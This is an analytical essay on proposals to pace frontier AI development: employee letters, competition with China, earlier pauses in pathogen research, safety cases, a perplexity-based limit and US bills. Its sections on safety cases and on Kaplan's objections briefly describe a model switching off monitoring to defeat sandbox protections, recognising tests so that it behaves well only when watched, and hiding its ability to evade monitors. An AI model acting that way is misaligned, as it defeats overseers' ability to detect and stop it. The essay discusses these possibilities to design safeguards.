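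Most employees did not sign. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces an early count that compared signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn and found that about 10% of employees had signed at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI, and 2% at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. The number of senior scientists who signed is more striking than the total. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

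Nate Soares of MIRI thought the wording was too soft. He wanted it to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but thought that far fewer people would have signed if it had included the word "stop". He was probably right, and broad support matters more than alarming language for a request to start building tools.

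The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, lists a different complaint, that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could in theory stop itself. The prisoner's dilemma is a fair answer for a long pause, but a weaker excuse for doing nothing, since companies showed within weeks that they could manage short pauses. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the statement and wrote that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. Amodei warned that some kinds of coordination between companies face legal obstacles, so they would need government support for part of this.

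### Doubts about motive

Critics suspected that the companies had something to gain. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had accused Clark of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Regulatory capture means shaping rules to suit an industry, for example by making compliance too expensive for new competitors. The June call also came as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). A claim that its models may soon build their own successors could attract investors as well as alarm them.

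The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), objected that Anthropic was using its best model for the very research it said was dangerous. He suggested that whichever company has the top model should not use it to develop frontier AI, while everyone else should have access to it. A rival could then use that model to build a better one and take the lead, so Howard was wrong that the frontier would by definition stop advancing. But he was right that Anthropic could have restrained itself without waiting for anyone else, and the 14-day wait it announced in November was a small step in that direction.

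Opponents of a slowdown have interests too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that technology companies have used the story of a race with China to win lighter regulation and military partnerships. Because both sides have motives, it helps to look at how a proposal would affect the people making it. Anthropic's proposal would require outsiders to verify that Anthropic had stopped, so it seems unlikely to be an attempt to escape constraints. But a pause that froze everyone in place would benefit whoever was ahead when it began.

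### Competition with China

American opponents of a pause worry most about competition from the Chinese government and Chinese companies. In July 2026, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat leading American systems on several benchmarks, Sacks warned that the United States could lose the race, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Goldstein complained that Anthropic's June call never mentions China, although no global pause is possible without China. He thinks Chinese officials have shown interest in safeguards largely to reduce the American lead.

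Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese developers can train their models on the outputs of American ones, which is called distillation, and can steal American methods and models. If the American models are weaker, there is less to copy. The careful developer's work partly helps the others keep up, which counts against the claim that a pause would just move the work elsewhere. This argument supports a short American slowdown better than a long one, because as Chinese developers catch up, they have less to gain from copying and are more able to advance by themselves.

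The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). At a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of these reported commitments limits how fast either country may develop AI. The United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting.

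An incident channel could still help with a later pause, because two governments that suspect each other of cheating need a way to ask about it. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the July statement, thinks an agreement could begin with the United States and China alone. A two-country agreement is much easier to imagine than a treaty among every country with a data centre.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to apply pressure to get one. In the first table, both sides value a joint pause at 3 and a continued race at 1. If the trailing side instead values the pause at less than 1, it prefers to keep racing even when it trusts the other side completely, so inspectors cannot solve this problem. A limit that let China catch up might win its agreement,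 but the American government might then prefer to race.

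## Who decides that the safety practices are good enough?

Even if the United States and China could verify a pause, they would still have to agree on when to end it. If the exit condition is too vague or too demanding for anyone to meet, the pause becomes a ban that nobody openly chose. The proposed condition for making mirror bacteria comes close to this, because the most informative evidence would come from the organism it forbids researchers to make. If the condition is only a date, work can resume even if nobody has learned anything. The influenza researchers of 2012 promised only to stop for 60 days.

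A date is still useful as a deadline for a decision, as long as the rules specify what happens if nobody decides in time. If work restarts automatically, researchers gain by stalling. If the pause continues automatically, officials can leave it in place with few consequences for themselves, as they did after missing their September 2025 deadline for a new pathogen policy.

| Pause | What had to be shown | Who judged | How long it took |
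|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Better knowledge of the hazards, or adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading | The scientists at Asilomar, nearly all from the field | 7 months |
| H5N1 influenza, 2012 | Nothing beyond the passing of 60 days | The researchers who had paused | 1 year |
| US funding pause, 2014 | That the funding agency had adopted a suitable review procedure | The US government | 38 months |
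| US suspension, 2025 | That agencies have issued guidance and review bodies exist | The US government | 19 months so far |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Stronger isolation and monitoring | OpenAI | 2 weeks; longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Additional safeguards that gave the company confidence | OpenAI | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Better security and alignment | Anthropic | At least 6 weeks; not yet over |

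In five of the seven cases, the people who wanted to resume the work decided whether they could. In the other two, the US government decided whether to lift pauses it had imposed itself. None of the seven required an outsider to confirm that the work had become safer.

### Researchers and companies as their own judges

The people doing the work usually understand it best, and they can decide quickly. OpenAI rebuilt its safeguards and restarted within weeks partly because it had nobody else to persuade. But those people also want the work to continue, and even honest ones tend to judge themselves leniently, as participants noticed at Asilomar.

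Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, applies this objection to Dario Amodei, whose company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when he called for a slowdown. Karpf, who has spent years criticizing technology executives' manifestos, grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it makes little difference, because nobody can rely on an industry to restrain itself against its own interests. Amodei seems to agree with much of this. Stanton (2026) reports, in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, that he warned in November that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves.

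Amodei's partial remedy, which he proposed in September, is to embed outside evaluators in the company. He writes that Anthropic has begun doing this. Voluntary commitments that companies signed with the White House later in September encourage others to do something similar. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) rejected Amodei's comparison of these evaluators to bank supervisors, arguing that banks listen to their supervisors only when the government can punish them.

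Karpf is right that an evaluator who can only report cannot stop a training run. But a company that restarts over its evaluators' public objections could still lose staff and customers. That depends on whether the evaluators are free to publish and whether enough people care.

### The US review board

For pathogen research, the 2026 US policy requires agencies to set up a single independent review body. The government wants it to include officials and experts from more than a dozen fields, including microbiology, clinical medicine, biosafety, cybersecurity, ethics, law enforcement and agricultural preparedness. This is a much broader group than the molecular biologists who met at Asilomar. The body must name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. Intelligence and defence agencies can give it information.

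The body reviews projects in the "potential" category, with a target of 90 days for each, and must publish a yearly report on its recommendations.

The body will be less independent than its name suggests, because the agencies that fund the research establish it and government officials sit on it. Its recommendation is supposed to "inform the funding agency's decisions", but the policy does not specify whether an agency could fund a project against its advice. The body also has to write its own charter and review criteria, and nobody can know what standard a project must meet until it does.

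It mainly has to establish that a project falls outside the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, which is a narrower question than whether a laboratory's safety practices are good enough. The quality of the laboratory's containment doesn't determine whether it passes that test.

The audits may matter more than the reviews. The 2017 panel relied on NIH to refer projects to it, but the new body will receive the declarations for every proposal agencies are considering, including those in which scientists declare that their work is not risky. Each year it may check a random sample of up to 25% of these negative declarations.

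A scientist who made one false declaration a year would face up to a 25% chance of an audit each time. Over five years, the chance of at least one audit would be:

1 − 0.75^5 ≈ 76%

That would be a serious deterrent when combined with a possible five-year loss of federal grants. But 25% is a maximum, and there is no minimum. If the body had staff to check only 2% of declarations, the five-year figure would fall to about 10%, and the auditors would still have to recognise a misdescribed project.

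Seven weeks after the deadline for establishing it, there was still no clear public sign that the body existed.

### Safety cases

In the third approach, the developer has to argue that an activity is safe enough in a particular setting, and other people try to find flaws in the argument. The argument, called a safety case, divides this main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

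For an AI training run, the main claim might be that the model will not cause serious harm outside the company during training. The developer could support this by arguing that the sandbox has no way out, that monitors would detect an escape attempt, and that staff could stop the run in time. The evidence might include records of experts' attempts to break out of the sandbox and timed shutdown drills.

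Ron Fouchier's 2015 calculation for his bird flu laboratory was nearly a safety case. Because he gave a separate figure for each precaution instead of just asserting that the laboratory was safe, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby could dispute the figures one at a time, and he conceded some of their points. But nobody had the job of deciding who was right, so the exchange did not settle whether the work should continue.

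One of his mistakes was to multiply the failure probabilities of protections that a single failure could defeat together. The same mistake is easy to make with AI. If each of the three protections above failed one time in ten, and the failures were independent, all three would fail together one time in 1,000. But a model that found a way to switch off the monitoring could defeat the second and third at once, because staff cannot respond to an alarm that never sounds. The chance of all three failing would then be closer to one in 100.

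Some of the evidence in a safety case may also get weaker as models improve. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects current ways of checking a model's alignment to degrade further and models to get better at noticing that they are being tested. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its behaviour is poor evidence of how it will act elsewhere.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on how to attack one another's safety cases by the time a model is first used (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Rivals have the expertise to do this, but they gain if a competitor's model is delayed, and they might learn its secrets. Governments would have less reason to delay a model unfairly, but they may struggle to hire reviewers who know as much as the developers.

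### A limit on how well a model predicts text

A number is harder to dispute than a document. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He published OpenAI's figures even though they would help competitors see where the company stood.

As a model reads a passage, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If *p*₁ is the probability it gave to the first token that actually appeared, *p*₂ the probability for the second, and so on for *N* tokens, then:

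*loss* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*

*perplexity* = e^*loss*

Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 25% would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, equivalent to choosing among four equally likely tokens. At 50%, the loss would be 0.69 and the perplexity 2.

Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction. He expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. Under his proposal, developers would therefore agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross it until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One advance he would consider sufficient is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Once developers had it, they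 would set the next limit.

This plan is attractive because a company can measure a model's loss before anyone has discovered which dangerous skills the model has. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that loss has also remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

Pachocki's proposal defines its exit condition much less precisely than its trigger. It does not specify how reliable the new monitors would have to be, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that it does not say who would judge.

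Comparing companies is also complicated by differences in how their models divide text into tokens. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. If two models have the same total loss of 20 on a sentence, the one that divides it into 20 tokens has a loss of 1.0 per token, while the one that divides it into 25 has a loss of 0.8. The second would seem closer to the limit even though it predicts the sentence no better. An auditor could fix this by giving both models the same text and dividing each model's total loss by the number of characters.

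### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss figures in return, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets out these drawbacks with his examples.

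A limit on loss would miss whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning, because loss measures only pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a combined measure of capability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved about 52% as fast as the best ones, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, the limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would be, and companies that could no longer improve pretraining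 would probably put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

Kaplan's second drawback is that a company could easily make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, but it could still write excellent software. An auditor would notice that trick, but would find it harder to tell whether a company had changed how it divides up text, or what it trains on, for good technical reasons or to evade the limit.

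The third drawback is that developers who could not improve pretraining would do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic, which has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, found evidence that flawed ones contributed to its recent incidents. A badly chosen limit could therefore make models more dangerous at a given level of ability.

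Larsen and colleagues add that unused training methods would accumulate under the limit, as they would during a long pause, and that someone could steal them. They support the proposal anyway, because it would still delay dangerous capabilities and developers could amend the limit as they found faults. They also consider the limit harder to game than a promise to write a "viable safety case".

Kaplan's examples make a convincing case against a limit on loss alone, but a weaker one against Pachocki's proposal, which included other measurements. Kaplan wants developers to track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are more closely related to the dangers, but harder to measure. A model that is good at evading monitors might also hide that skill during a test, and a company's estimate of how much AI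 speeds up its research depends on what it thinks its staff would have achieved without AI. It would make sense to stop when any measure crosses its limit, and to have auditors check all of them.

### What Amodei wants in law

Amodei's November essay lists five elements for legislation on frontier AI:

- requirements to assess risks;
- testing and auditing;
- evaluators embedded in companies;
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors without people;
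- measures to pace the frontier as a whole.

The speed limit would turn Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait into a longer, compulsory one for every frontier company. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, puts Amodei's proposed wait at 60 to 90 days. Like any exit condition that is only a date, a wait on its own can end before safety problems are fixed. It would be much more useful if evaluators tested the model during that time and could extend the wait when they found a problem. Kaplan suggested using his measures alongside the wait, which could give evaluators a basis for that decision.

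Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, he adds that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. This liability would give companies a reason to look for dangers the evaluators had missed. Without it, companies could end up doing only enough to pass an official test.

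Lifland thinks Amodei's plan is too weak. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. If China refused and seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. When the pause ends would therefore depend partly on diplomacy, and the research could restart without having become any safer.

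### The bills before Congress

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who evaluates | Main powers | Status |
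|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | Blocking dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Revised version of a July bill |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | No release of an advanced model without approval | New bill |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding standards, blocking of releases, limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |

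The SAFE AI Act comes closest to answering Karpf, because government penalties would back its evaluators. It would let federal officials require companies to keep a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties.

The bills also differ in when someone has to judge a model. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, but the intrusions of summer 2026 involved models that companies were still testing. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would examine a model earlier, before the company used it internally but after most of its training. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain emergency powers to order a halt. Most of the Act's other measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress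 passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until mid-2028.

None of the bills is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor. Two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, led the original FRONTIER Act, which aimed to replace a patchwork of state rules with national ones (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer.

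Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Stanton reports that their leaders have joined calls for AI legislation. President Trump may still resist it, and overriding a veto would require a two-thirds majority in each chamber.
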